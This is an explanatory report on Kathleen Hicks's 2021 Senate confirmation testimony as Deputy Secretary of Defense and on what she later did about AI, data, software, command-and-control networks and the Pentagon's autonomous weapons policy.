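# Kathleen Hicks's 2021 confirmation testimony on technology, AI and innovation

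## What was the hearing, and what job was Hicks being confirmed for?

Kathleen Hicks was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking civilian at the Pentagon, from February 2021 to January 2025. On 2 February 2021 she appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee, which examines the president's nominees for senior defence posts before the full Senate votes on them. Two committee documents record what she said she would do in office. *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Honorable Kathleen H. Hicks* (2021) is the transcript of that morning's hearing. *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Kathleen Hicks* contains her written replies to questions the committee had sent her beforehand, and is 96 pages long with the questions included. Everything she promised about artificial intelligence by name is in the written replies. The hearing was mostly about nuclear weapons, money, sexual assault,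 ships and cyber attacks.

### The office and its powers

Under section 132 of title 10 of the US Code, the deputy secretary of defense does whatever the secretary assigns, and may act for the secretary on any matter unless a law or an order from above forbids it. Another statute makes the deputy the department's chief operating officer, accountable for its management, performance and strategic plan. Dickstein (2021), in *Senate confirms Hicks as first woman to serve as Pentagon’s No. 2*, wrote that deputies had typically run the department's daily business, but that Hicks might have a higher profile. Some senators worried about civilian control of the military because the new secretary, Lloyd Austin, was a recently retired general. Austin had responded partly by saying that Hicks would have a major role in policy, according to Military Times' *Senate confirms Kathleen Hicks as DoD's No.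 2* (2021).

The deputy influences technology mainly through the budget. The Pentagon decides what to buy through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, a process the Senate Armed Services Committee described as fundamentally unchanged for nearly half a century. Officials set priorities, turn them into a spending plan for several years, draw the next year's request to Congress from that plan, and then spend what Congress grants. Hicks wrote on page 39 of her answers that deputies had traditionally played a leading role in this process and that she expected to do the same. She would also co-chair the Deputy's Management Action Group, the senior forum for matching money to strategy, with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. There, a deputy could argue for spending more on unmanned boats and less on an old aircraft. Her first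 budget, for fiscal year 2022, would also be the first in a decade without the Budget Control Act's spending caps.

Congress had just enlarged the job. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 removed the legal basis for the Pentagon's Chief Management Officer, who was supposed to reform its business operations, and gave many of the post's duties to the deputy. David Norquist, the outgoing deputy, then signed over much of the work to the comptroller's office and the office that evaluates programme costs, in memoranda dated 11 January 2021, so Hicks would inherit responsibility for work he had already assigned. In writing she called the arrangement reasonable and promised to review it. At the hearing she told Senator Angus King of Maine that, as chief operating officer, the deputy "bears the brunt" of the responsibility. King replied that when many people are responsible, no one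 is. He wanted "one throat to choke", and asked her to consider giving the function to a single person in her office (page 76 of the transcript).

This portfolio matters for AI because the department's old business systems hold much of the data that an AI tool for supply or finance would need. Hicks said there were more than 2,000 of these systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had rated the effort to modernise them "high risk" since 1995.

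### From prototype to purchase

In her spoken testimony, Hicks talked about technology mostly in terms of buying it rather than inventing it. A *programme of record* is a weapon or system with its own approved, continuing line in the defence budget. A new device without such a line can have a working prototype and keen users but no money to buy it in quantity. Defence officials call this gap between prototype and large-scale purchase the *valley of death* because many technologies fail there. The yearly appropriations cycle widens the gap. Congress grants money one fiscal year at a time, and the Pentagon begins preparing each request long before the year starts, so an official who finds a useful product today may wait a year or two for the funds to buy it.

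King said that small technology firms had largely given up on the Pentagon because even filling out the forms cost too much, and he asked Hicks to consider how the procurement system looks to a 12-person software company. Hicks agreed, saying that the data she had seen showed very few new suppliers coming in and that small companies cannot survive on research money alone (pages 78 and 79). As a remedy, she suggested to Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico putting prototypes into field experiments and major exercises, showing that they work, and taking the results to Congress. She also wanted to rethink "new starts", programmes that receive money for the first time, because software changes much faster than the appropriations cycle (page 85).

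This diagnosis is sound, and nobody on the committee disputed it, but she committed to little. On new starts, for instance, she said only that she would want to "get in and understand what makes sense".

### What an answer beginning "If confirmed" is worth

Before a hearing, the committee sends the nominee advance policy questions, sorted by subject, and it publishes them with the answers. In many of them, the committee cites a statute or an official study's finding, asks whether the nominee agrees, and then asks what she would do about it. Hicks began a large share of her replies with "If confirmed".

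The phrase "if confirmed" is partly etiquette, since a nominee must not behave as though the Senate had already consented. The chairman asked Hicks on the record whether she had done anything to presume the outcome, and she said no (page 9 of the transcript). The word "confirmed" has 67 entries in the transcript's index. A reader learns a good deal more from the verb after the phrase than from the phrase itself.

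In her written answers, Hicks very often promised to "review" or "assess" a matter, such as the reassigned management duties, the communication of budget information to Congress, or the requirements process. She could keep such a promise by reading a memorandum. Other answers name actions that an outsider could later check. On page 43, she promised regular meetings with the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI, and a set of metrics to track progress. Her firmest replies are to the seven questions that close the document, on whether she agrees "without qualification" to testify on request, hand over records, protect witnesses from retaliation, and so on. She answered "Yes" to each, though these questions also contain the words "if confirmed".

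There are further reasons to read the answers cautiously. They have no legal force, and if an official ignores them, the committee's remedy is to call her back to explain. The secretary also decides the deputy's duties, so Hicks could not promise much on her own authority. When the committee asked whether the Pentagon's policy chief would report to her or to Austin, she wrote that she would support Austin's decisions. Some passages also look like stock text, and it would be a mistake to read fine shades of meaning into them. One paragraph about a "healthy and vibrant relationship" with the Joint Staff answers two consecutive questions word for word, although the second asked how she would divide particular responsibilities with the Vice Chairman.

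Senators were familiar with the pledges nominees make at confirmation hearings. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York told Hicks that every defence secretary since Dick Cheney had claimed to take sexual assault seriously, and spoke of "empty promises" (page 51 of the transcript). Hicks said she knew it was difficult to hear one nominee after another make the same pledge, and she made the pledge too.

### Hicks's path to the nomination

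Hicks had spent most of her career at the Pentagon, which she would manage if confirmed. She joined in 1993 and first drafted planning guidance. From 2009 to 2012 she was deputy under secretary for strategy, plans and forces. She led the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of military strategy, and the January 2012 strategic guidance, which adapted the strategy to a shrinking budget. She then served until 2013 as principal deputy to the under secretary for policy, helping to run an organisation of 950 people.

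Hicks had deep experience of strategy and Pentagon procedure, but much less of acquisition. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia said that none of the Biden administration's defence appointees so far had extensive acquisition or industry experience (page 68). Hicks accepted that the department needed such people, and said that filling the acquisition and research posts was among Austin's highest priorities. When the committee asked what she had managed, the largest organisation she cited had 950 people, while the department she was about to run employs nearly three million.

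After leaving government, she led the international security programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She also sat on the National Defense Strategy Commission, a twelve-member panel that Congress had set up to evaluate the Pentagon's 2018 strategy. At the hearing, the committee's outgoing chairman, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, credited her with helping to write the strategy, and she pointed out that the commission's job had been to evaluate it.

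Both supporters and opponents of higher defence spending could cite Hicks's record. The commission had recommended that the defence budget grow by three to five per cent a year above inflation. But in "Getting to Less", a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Hicks had argued that the Pentagon could eventually cut its annual costs by $20 billion to $30 billion if it first spent some money on reform. Inhofe asked whether she stood by the growth figure. She said she did, as a rule of thumb for carrying out the 2018 strategy. That left open how much a new strategy would need. The committee also asked her in writing to estimate the initial spending on reform. She gave no figure, but listed examples of what it might fund, including artificial intelligence and robotics (page 19 of the answers).

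Finally, she had led the team that reviewed the Pentagon for President Biden's transition. She told Heinrich that the outgoing administration had drafted a 2022 budget but had not shared it with her team in the usual way, and warned that the new administration's request would probably be late as a result (page 87 of the transcript).

### The morning of 2 February

Inhofe, a Republican, was chairing the committee for the last time before Jack Reed of Rhode Island, a Democrat, took over. Robert Gates, who had been defence secretary under presidents of both parties, introduced Hicks by video link and praised, among other things, her "mastery of bureaucratic black arts". Twenty-three senators, several of them attending remotely, then questioned her in five-minute turns. The session ran from 9:33 to 12:19.

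Nuclear forces took up more of the hearing than any other subject, partly because of Hicks's future duties. Austin had been on the board of the weapons maker Raytheon and had withdrawn from all decisions involving the company. Those decisions would go to the deputy or another senior official, and Washington Examiner's *Senate confirms Kathleen Hicks as Biden’s deputy defense secretary* reported that Hicks would oversee them. They were likely to include the replacement for the country's ageing land-based nuclear missiles. Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked her to commit to fielding the new missile on schedule. She supported keeping and modernising nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, but would not promise a date because she had not seen the programme's internal figures (pages 45 to 47).

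Hicks managed to satisfy senators who disagreed about the size of the budget. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who called $740 billion a year unconscionable, got her to agree that the total could fall if leaders accepted some risk. Hicks told Rick Scott of Florida, who feared cuts, that a slightly higher or lower total mattered less than the capabilities it bought. Six senators raised sexual assault, and she said she was open to taking the decision to prosecute away from commanders. Roger Wicker of Mississippi pressed her on a Trump administration plan for 405 crewed ships by 2051. She liked some of its themes, including greater use of autonomy, but noted that the plan itself called for more analysis to validate its numbers. The cyber questions followed the recent discovery that Russian hackers had entered government networks through SolarWinds software. Hicks backed the existing policy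 of operating inside foreign networks to get early warning of attacks, and asked for a closer look at who oversaw it.

AI hardly came up at the hearing. The index of the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, which counts all speakers' words together, has three entries for "artificial", fewer than for "Alaska". It has 44 for "nuclear", 34 for "budget", 29 for "cyber", 19 for "sexual" and nine for "shipbuilding".

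Hicks made none of the three references to artificial intelligence. Inhofe, in his opening statement, read out a passage about adversaries who had jumped ahead in hypersonic weapons and AI (page 11). Reed put AI first in a list of technologies that the department had to harness, before quantum computing, biotechnology and cybersecurity (page 15). Heinrich said he believed Hicks had mentioned it, though she had not done so in the hearing, and asked how she would get new technology out of laboratories (page 84). She replied with her points about experiments and the valley of death and did not name AI. In her opening statement as delivered, she had made China the standard for US planning and promised to increase the "speed and scale of innovation in our force", again without naming AI. When Reed asked her which developments since 2018 might change the strategy, she picked quantum computing,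 hypersonic missiles and threats to the US advantage under the sea (page 27).

A nominee mostly answers what senators ask, and no senator asked Hicks about AI as such, so how little she said about it at the hearing doesn't show that she thought it unimportant. The committee did ask about AI in writing, and she replied at some length. Three senators also said they would send further questions after the hearing, on nuclear deterrence, cost savings, the workforce, logistics and diversity. The transcript does not include those exchanges, so the count of three covers only what people said in the room.

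Her confirmation was never in much doubt. Four Republicans, Mike Rounds, Thom Tillis, Dan Sullivan and Kevin Cramer, told her during the hearing that they would support her. The committee approved the nomination by voice vote on 4 February, and Reed, by then chairman, spoke of "strong, bipartisan support" in the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Statement on Committee Vote to Advance Hicks Nomination*. The full Senate confirmed her on 8 February, also by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. She was the first woman the Senate had confirmed for the job, though Christine Fox had been acting deputy for six months under President Obama, as The Sentinel's *Joe Biden's Deputy Defence Secy Pick Confirmed by Senate* noted. Austin swore Hicks in at the Pentagon on 9 February, and The Diplomatic Times' *Kathleen H. Hicks Confirmed as First Woman U.S. Deputy Secretary of Defense*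 (2021) reproduced his post welcoming her as the 35th deputy secretary.

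## What did she promise on AI, data and software, and what did she do?

Most of what Hicks wrote about AI concerns the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). On page 43 of her answers, she called it her "primary tool" for bringing AI into the department's missions. Before the end of 2021, she had decided to merge it into a larger office. She also promised metrics of AI adoption, but there is less evidence that she delivered them.

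A Pentagon memorandum of 27 June 2018 created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), but the Army, Navy and Air Force kept their own data, programmes and money. The JAIC's director reported to the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's computer networks, until Congress changed this arrangement a month before Hicks's hearing.

### Whom did the JAIC report to?

On page 43, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hicks for the pros and cons of the JAIC's reporting line, but wrongly said that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 had directed the JAIC to report to the Secretary of Defense. Section 232 of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), put the director directly under the Deputy Secretary, the post Hicks was nominated for, "without intervening authority". Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from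 the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* and FedScoop's *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes* also describe the JAIC as reporting to the Deputy Secretary.

The arrangement was also due to expire two years after the act's passage, at the start of 2023, unless the deputy decided to continue it and told the defence committees at least 30 days before it expired. The rule covered the JAIC and "any successor".

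Hicks didn't correct the committee. She wrote that AI needed "continued, visible support" from senior leaders, and promised to assess whether the arrangement let those leaders see what the department was doing with AI and hold people accountable for it. This promise mattered more than most because, if she was confirmed, the law would give her the decision about the arrangement.

The same act strengthened the JAIC in other ways. It added buying AI to the department's required activities, where the earlier law had covered only developing it and putting it into use. It required the secretary to issue regulations within 180 days so that the JAIC's director could find, share and reuse the armed forces' data and models. It also set up a board of outside advisers that had to meet at least once a quarter. The data provision was probably the most valuable, because a central office cannot build a tool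 that predicts when a helicopter part will fail without maintenance records from the service that flies the helicopter.

### Why did she replace it?

Besides reviewing the reporting line, Hicks had promised to make the JAIC her main instrument for AI, meet its leaders regularly, and track metrics of AI adoption through the forums that the deputy secretary chairs. When asked how she would handle concerns about the new structure, she pointed to the AI Executive Steering Group, where the services and combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) could object to how the department was introducing AI.

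She began roughly as promised. In June 2021 she announced the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, which sent teams to the combatant commands to organize their data and help them try out AI tools. In December she ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It opened in February 2022 and absorbed the JAIC, the office of the Chief Data Officer, and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers. Its head reported to Hicks, so she kept the direct reporting line she had promised to assess.

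She justified the merger by arguing that AI depends on data and software, and that three separate offices were working on parts of the same problem. A command that wanted a tool to forecast its fuel needs, for example, might have needed the data office for the records, the JAIC to build the model, and engineers from elsewhere to put the result on a working network. Nobody below the deputy was responsible for all of it. Nextgov's *NDAA Inclusions Prioritize Pentagon Emerging Technology Pursuits* (2021) called the move necessary because the department reportedly lacked a full picture of its own AI work.

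There is also a case against the merger. The JAIC was three and a half years old, and Congress had given it a new reporting line, new powers and a board of advisers less than a year earlier. A merger takes up the time of staff who should be building things, and it confuses everyone who deals with them. In the next defence authorisation act, passed that same December, Congress still assigned work to the JAIC's director by title. Putting AI in the same office as data management and digital services could also easily leave it with less of the leadership's attention.

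I think Hicks had the better argument, mainly because of the data problem. The 2021 act had tried to solve it by giving the JAIC's director a right of access to other people's data. Putting the data office and the AI office under one official was more direct, although it still left most of the data with the services. It is harder to judge whether the merger was worth the lost time. The CDAO's first permanent chief, Craig Martell, who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, arrived in mid-2022 and left in the spring of 2024. His successor had less than a year before the administration ended.

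Hicks did not literally keep her promise about the "primary tool", since the JAIC ceased to exist in her second year. But the point of the promise was that she would drive AI adoption through a central office answering to her, and she did that throughout her time in the job. In August 2023, for instance, she set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to work out where the department could safely use generative AI, which produces text and images. She had not anticipated that technology in her 2021 answers. The task force finished in December 2024, and the department followed it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit for trying out such tools quickly.

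The CDAO remained after Hicks left office, but it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Congress had tried in 2021 to prevent such a layer of management between the department's AI chief and the deputy.

### Did the metrics of AI adoption appear?

Hicks was more specific than usual about metrics. She said she would create "a series of metrics to gauge progress against AI transformation", and would work with the JAIC, the Chief Information Officer and the Chief Data Officer to track and display them and use them in decisions. She did not say what they would measure. They might have counted AI projects, the people using them or the hours saved. These can move in different directions, since a department can double its number of pilot projects without any unit changing how it works.

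Hicks also did not promise to publish anything. The metrics were for the department's own leaders, so the lack of a public scoreboard would not by itself show that she had failed to build an internal one.

By the autumn of 2021, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who had questioned Hicks at the hearing, wanted to put the requirement into law. He drafted a five-page Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Metrics Act. According to Nextgov's *Senate Bill Would Require New Metrics to Fuse Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he was following a recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study the technology. In December, ten months after Hicks took office, Nextgov reported that the department had no explicit metrics for how well it was carrying out its AI work.

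A provision along the same lines became section 226 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The text, in AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 226*, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to review where the department could use AI, and to set performance objectives with metrics attached. It was much more detailed than Hicks's promise, and it divided up the work:

- The military departments had to assess their shortages of people skilled in software, data science and AI, and set targets for recruiting and training them.
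- The secretary had to assess spending on AI research and on the testing of AI systems.
- The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to measure the use of AI in wargames, exercises and experiments.
- The acquisition chief had to do the same for supply and maintenance.
- The comptroller had to do it for office functions such as personnel, budgeting, audit, property and health care.

The law set a deadline in late June 2022 and required a report to the defence committees within 120 days of the review's completion. That report, too, was for Congress, not the public.

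A Senate proposal from September 2022, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), would also have required a review that sorted AI into categories such as robotics and natural language processing, followed by a report on how the findings fitted the department's AI strategies and its section 226 objectives. The proposal implies that the objectives existed or soon would, but it is weak evidence that anyone was using them.

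Hicks had promised a measure of AI adoption. The closest thing to it was Pulse, a set of dashboards on which senior officials could follow progress towards the department's strategic and management goals. Pulse fits her wish to use metrics to run the department, but it covered management in general rather than AI adoption specifically.

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had not yet defined its AI workforce or identified who belonged to it. This matters for the first item in section 226, because the department cannot calculate its shortage of AI specialists until it decides who counts as one. Hicks therefore seems to have kept the promise in part. She built the means of tracking goals, and Congress made metrics for AI a legal duty, but nearly three years into her tenure the department still could not supply this basic figure.

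### Data and Advana

Hicks's answers on data are short and mostly general. On page 16 the committee asked her to appraise Advana, the department's shared platform for collecting and analysing its data. She replied in two sentences that data is "a strategic asset" and that modern tools help the department to use it, but did not mention Advana. On page 21 she said that the department should use "every means available" to modernise its budgeting, including data analysis. On page 30 she promised to work with data officials towards "a shared objective of data transparency and use".

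She was more specific about how the department might use data. She wanted models to predict when military units were likely to fall below the required state of readiness, so that commanders could act beforehand (page 17). She also proposed using data to find out which of the department's purchasing procedures worked best (page 34).

At the hearing, Hicks's best example came from the Pentagon's financial audit, which Congress had pressed it to undergo like any other federal agency. When Senator Tim Kaine asked how she would use the results, she said that the auditors' work had turned up spare parts that units in the field needed and that "we did not know we had" (page 68 of the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript). She thought the audit was showing the department how to make better decisions with data. But when Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked how to measure progress against sexual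 harassment, Hicks said that the department had not collected recent data on it (page 60).

The committee also asked what powers the Chief Data Officer should have. Hicks said she would make sure his existing powers were enough, and that she understood he believed they were.

In office she went well beyond these answers. In her May 2021 memorandum, *Creating Data Advantage*, she ordered every part of the department to share its data as widely as possible, list it in a common catalogue, and make it available in machine-readable formats. She also made Advana the standard analysis platform for the department's top officials. Officials who wanted to keep a database closed now had to argue against her order. Seven months later she merged the Chief Data Officer's office into the CDAO, which suggests she no longer thought the existing arrangements were enough.

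Her *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* of November 2023 followed the same reasoning. It replaced separate strategies for AI and data, and treated good data as the necessary foundation for analysis and then AI.

The audit independently checks whether data is accurate, which an order to share data does not ensure. On page 31 of her answers, Hicks had promised to meet the heads of the services and agencies at the start of each fiscal year, set them numerical goals, and follow their progress. The department was then aiming for a clean result by 2027. It failed the audit every year she was in office because it could not give the auditors enough reliable evidence about what it owned and spent. In early 2024, the Marine Corps became the first service to pass. The audit is a hard test, since it covers only financial records and the Pentagon had never passed before she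 arrived, but Hicks had chosen the example herself.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the CDAO to restructure Advana and build a "War Data Platform" from it, with the department's financial work handled separately. The department is keeping the idea of one shared platform but changing the version that Hicks made standard.

### Software in increments

Hicks and the committee agreed most easily on software. The committee asked whether the Pentagon should copy the private sector and improve its technology through small advances in quick succession. Hicks said yes, and that this was "particularly true for software", which she said was central to every major mission and weapon (page 38).

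The Pentagon traditionally writes down everything a system must do, pays a contractor to build it, tests it, and delivers it years later. That makes some sense for an aircraft carrier, but by the time software arrives this way, the users' needs and the enemy's methods will have changed. A team that delivers a basic version in a few months can find out what is wrong with it and correct the next one.

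By 2021 the department had rules that allowed this. Its Adaptive Acquisition Framework lets managers choose from several purchasing procedures, including one for software, depending on what they are buying. Hicks promised to encourage wider use of such alternatives (pages 34 and 38). She also said the department had made "significant progress" on software in recent years and she would build on it (page 37). These were promises to continue work already under way, and they would have been difficult to break.

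She approved a software modernisation strategy in February 2022, a year after the hearing. It called for common cloud computing services, links between the department's "software factories" (teams with shared tools for writing, testing and releasing code), and changes to the rules that slowed them down. This is the least disputed part of her programme. In March 2025 Hegseth, who reversed much else, told the department to make the software procedure its preferred way of buying software.

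### Machine-to-machine command and CJADC2

In early 2021 Hicks said less about Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to connect the services' weapons and sensors, than about any other part of this subject. CJADC2 is meant to let an Air Force sensor, for example, pass a target to a Navy ship without anyone retyping the coordinates. She wrote on page 38 that she had "read about" it and would meet the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to understand how it would affect the way the US fights.

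On page 54, the committee asked what the department was doing to make machine-to-machine command a reality. Hicks said the main obstacle was that the services' machines, and sometimes machines within a single service, exchange information in different formats. She said the department had short-term and long-term plans to address this, and that she looked forward to briefings.

Her other answers cover parts of the same system. To keep the radio links working under attack, the department was developing signals that are harder to jam, antennas that focus their beams in one direction, and networks that reroute messages when an enemy blocks a path (pages 54 and 55). A chain of this kind works only if each machine can read what the previous one sent. In the part on space, she described how one should work (pages 73 and 74). Satellites detect and track a missile, then pass the track to the Missile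 Defense Agency's command system, which manages the engagement. Other satellites can relay the track straight to the weapon meant to shoot the missile down.

None of this committed her to delivering anything, but CJADC2 became one of the projects she pushed hardest. The CDAO ran the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises in which commands tried out shared data and software together, much as she had recommended at the hearing for new technology in general. In February 2024 she announced that a first "minimum viable capability" was ready for use. This is a software industry term for the simplest version that does something useful.

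She gave few details of what this version could do, so outsiders had little basis for judging it. In April 2025, three months after she left, the Government Accountability Office reported on the wider effort. It found that the department still had no framework for guiding the services' investments in CJADC2 or measuring their progress. Each service was building its own parts, and nobody could say how close the parts were to working together.

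## What did she say about autonomous systems and their responsible use, and what followed?

In her testimony, Hicks spoke well of autonomous systems, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, but she did not promise to buy any or mention limits on autonomous weapons. After taking office, she signed a new version of the Pentagon's policy on those weapons and launched Replicator, an attempt to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

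### Cheap aircraft, uncrewed ships and older platforms

The committee asked about Skyborg, an Air Force programme to pair uncrewed aircraft with its most advanced fighters. Hicks wrote on page 54 of her answers that such teaming had "significant potential for providing a potentially attritable force multiplier". An *attritable* aircraft is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. A pilot might send one ahead to locate enemy air defences. Hicks added that the department should always look for ways to gain an operational benefit at lower cost and with less risk to human safety.

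The committee then noted that Russia and China had started similar programmes, and asked how the United States could keep its lead. Hicks suggested, without committing to it, that the department "could" run more joint experiments, including some outside programmes of record and the combatant commands' big exercises. Units could use them to work out new tactics and to "lay the foundation for warfighter operational trust". Trust matters because a pilot who has to watch an uncrewed wingman constantly gains little from having one.

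On page 38, the committee observed that modern sensors threaten large, expensive ships and aircraft, and asked Hicks what she thought of spreading the capabilities of such platforms across many cheaper systems. It then asked the hardest question on this subject, which was whether she would buy fewer traditional platforms if the budget could not cover both. She gave nearly the same answer to each question, saying she would work with the Joint Staff, the services and the Pentagon's cost analysts "to understand the balance and cost impact".

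She had been bolder on page 21, where she agreed that tight budgets lead to better decisions and said that both the department and Congress had struggled to give up older programmes. But she declined to apply that principle. This was prudent, because every ship and aircraft has defenders in Congress, but it left the committee without an answer.

She said a little more about ships. She promised to work with the Navy secretary to fund early prototypes, which would reduce the technical risk of new vessels, including large uncrewed ones (pages 56 and 57). She also told Senator Wicker that she was "attracted to" the Navy plan's focus on autonomy (page 31 of the transcript). That was the only time anyone used the word "autonomy" at the hearing, according to the index of the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript.

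Skyborg's software first flew an aircraft in April 2021, and the Air Force carried the work over into a larger programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In April 2024 it chose two companies, Anduril and General Atomics, to build prototypes, and both designs flew in 2025. Air Force leaders expected each aircraft to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35 fighter. That is well over $20 million, a high price for an aircraft meant to be "attritable", or cheap enough to risk losing.

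### What she said about limits

Hicks makes no commitment in either document on the ethics of military AI, human judgment over the use of force, or limits on autonomous weapons. The transcript's index has no entry for "autonomous", "unmanned", "drone", "ethics" or "human". In the written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee document, "ethics" appears only in connection with Lloyd Austin's withdrawal from decisions about Raytheon. Her remark about "human safety" comes closest, but it refers to keeping aircrew out of danger, not to the safety of people a weapon might strike.

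The committee never asked Hicks about the responsible use of autonomous systems. Its questions about the JAIC concerned the reporting line, and those about Skyborg concerned tactics and speed. Her silence on responsible use is therefore poor evidence of what she thought, but it does mean she made no promise on the subject that her later actions could keep or break.

The omission is still odd, because the existing policy gave the deputy secretary a personal role in approving autonomous weapons.

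### The rules she inherited

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons was Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

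The central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To enforce it, the 2012 directive set up a special review in which two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. They had to be satisfied with its testing, its safeguards against failure and tampering, and its legality.

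Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt from this review, and so were autonomous systems that jam or disable equipment without physical force. Human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack were also exempt, as long as they did not select people as targets. The standard example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

The three reviewers could also ask the deputy secretary to waive every requirement except the legal review "in cases of urgent military operational need". Hicks would have the power to grant these waivers if the Senate confirmed her.

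She also inherited five ethical principles for AI, which the department had adopted in February 2020. They cover office software as well as weapons:

- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the staff involved understand how the system works and can audit its data and design.
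- *Reliable*: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The last two are the most useful for weapons because engineers can test for them, while it is much harder to check whether someone has exercised "appropriate" judgment.

### The responsible AI memorandum

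On 26 May 2021, less than four months into the job, Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021). She applied them to "AI-enabled autonomous systems" and told the JAIC to coordinate their implementation.

The memorandum sets out six "foundational tenets", which are areas of work. The department was to establish oversight of AI, earn users' trust through training and testing, and build safeguards into the whole process of developing and buying it. It was also to write those safeguards into the military's formal requirements, cooperate with allies, companies and universities, and train its workforce. The tenet on trust repeats the phrase from her Skyborg answer but adds detail, calling for a testing framework that would monitor systems in real time, measure an algorithm's confidence in its results, and collect feedback from users.

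The memorandum sets deadlines, unlike most of her testimony. Offices had 14 days to name members of a Responsible AI Working Council. The council had 90 days to draft a plan and 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish it. Edwards (2022) reported in *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation* that the department released the plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022. That was eight months after the deadline, although the council may have finished an internal version sooner.

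The pathway turned the six tenets into dozens of tasks and named an office to carry out each one. In November 2023 the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, published a toolkit with checklists to help project teams identify risks. These measures gave staff a procedure to follow, but it is hard to show that the procedure ever changed or stopped a weapon, because the department does not normally publish such decisions.

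### The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09

Hicks approved a new version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The central rule about human judgment stayed the same, and so did the two-stage review. The main changes were these:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The policy chief and the Vice Chairman, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding |
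| Modified weapons | New testing after changes | Also a new senior review, if changes to the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings go beyond the earlier approval |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on an attack | The timeframe the commander intends | The timeframe and the geographic area |
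| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| AI | No separate rules | The five ethical principles apply |

The rule on modified weapons is probably the most valuable addition. A software update can greatly change how a weapon behaves without changing its appearance, and the old approval would then provide little assurance. The new exemption, by contrast, reduces oversight, though only for attacks on equipment. A fleet of uncrewed boats can now carry weapons that select and attack incoming drones or missiles under an operator's supervision, without any senior review. The department was about to buy such boats in large numbers.

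Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack, though many people believe it does. The phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that would attack people, but a developer who wants to build one must go through the review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

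An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called Hicks's revision of the autonomous weapons policy "a clarification, not a major change". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, presented the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update since 2012. The official's description fits the central rule, which is identical, but "clarification" understates the new obligations on software changes and the AI principles.

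### Critics and the Pentagon's replies

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the main complaint in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The organisation accepts that human judgment is essential for complying with the laws of war, but argues that Hicks's revision missed a chance to explain how much human judgment a weapon needs. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the same point in almost the same words, so the two should count as one objection.

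The US government had already replied in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. This argument has some merit. A sailor defending a ship against twenty missiles cannot approve twenty separate shots, but the captain can decide when to switch on the defensive system and which directions it covers.

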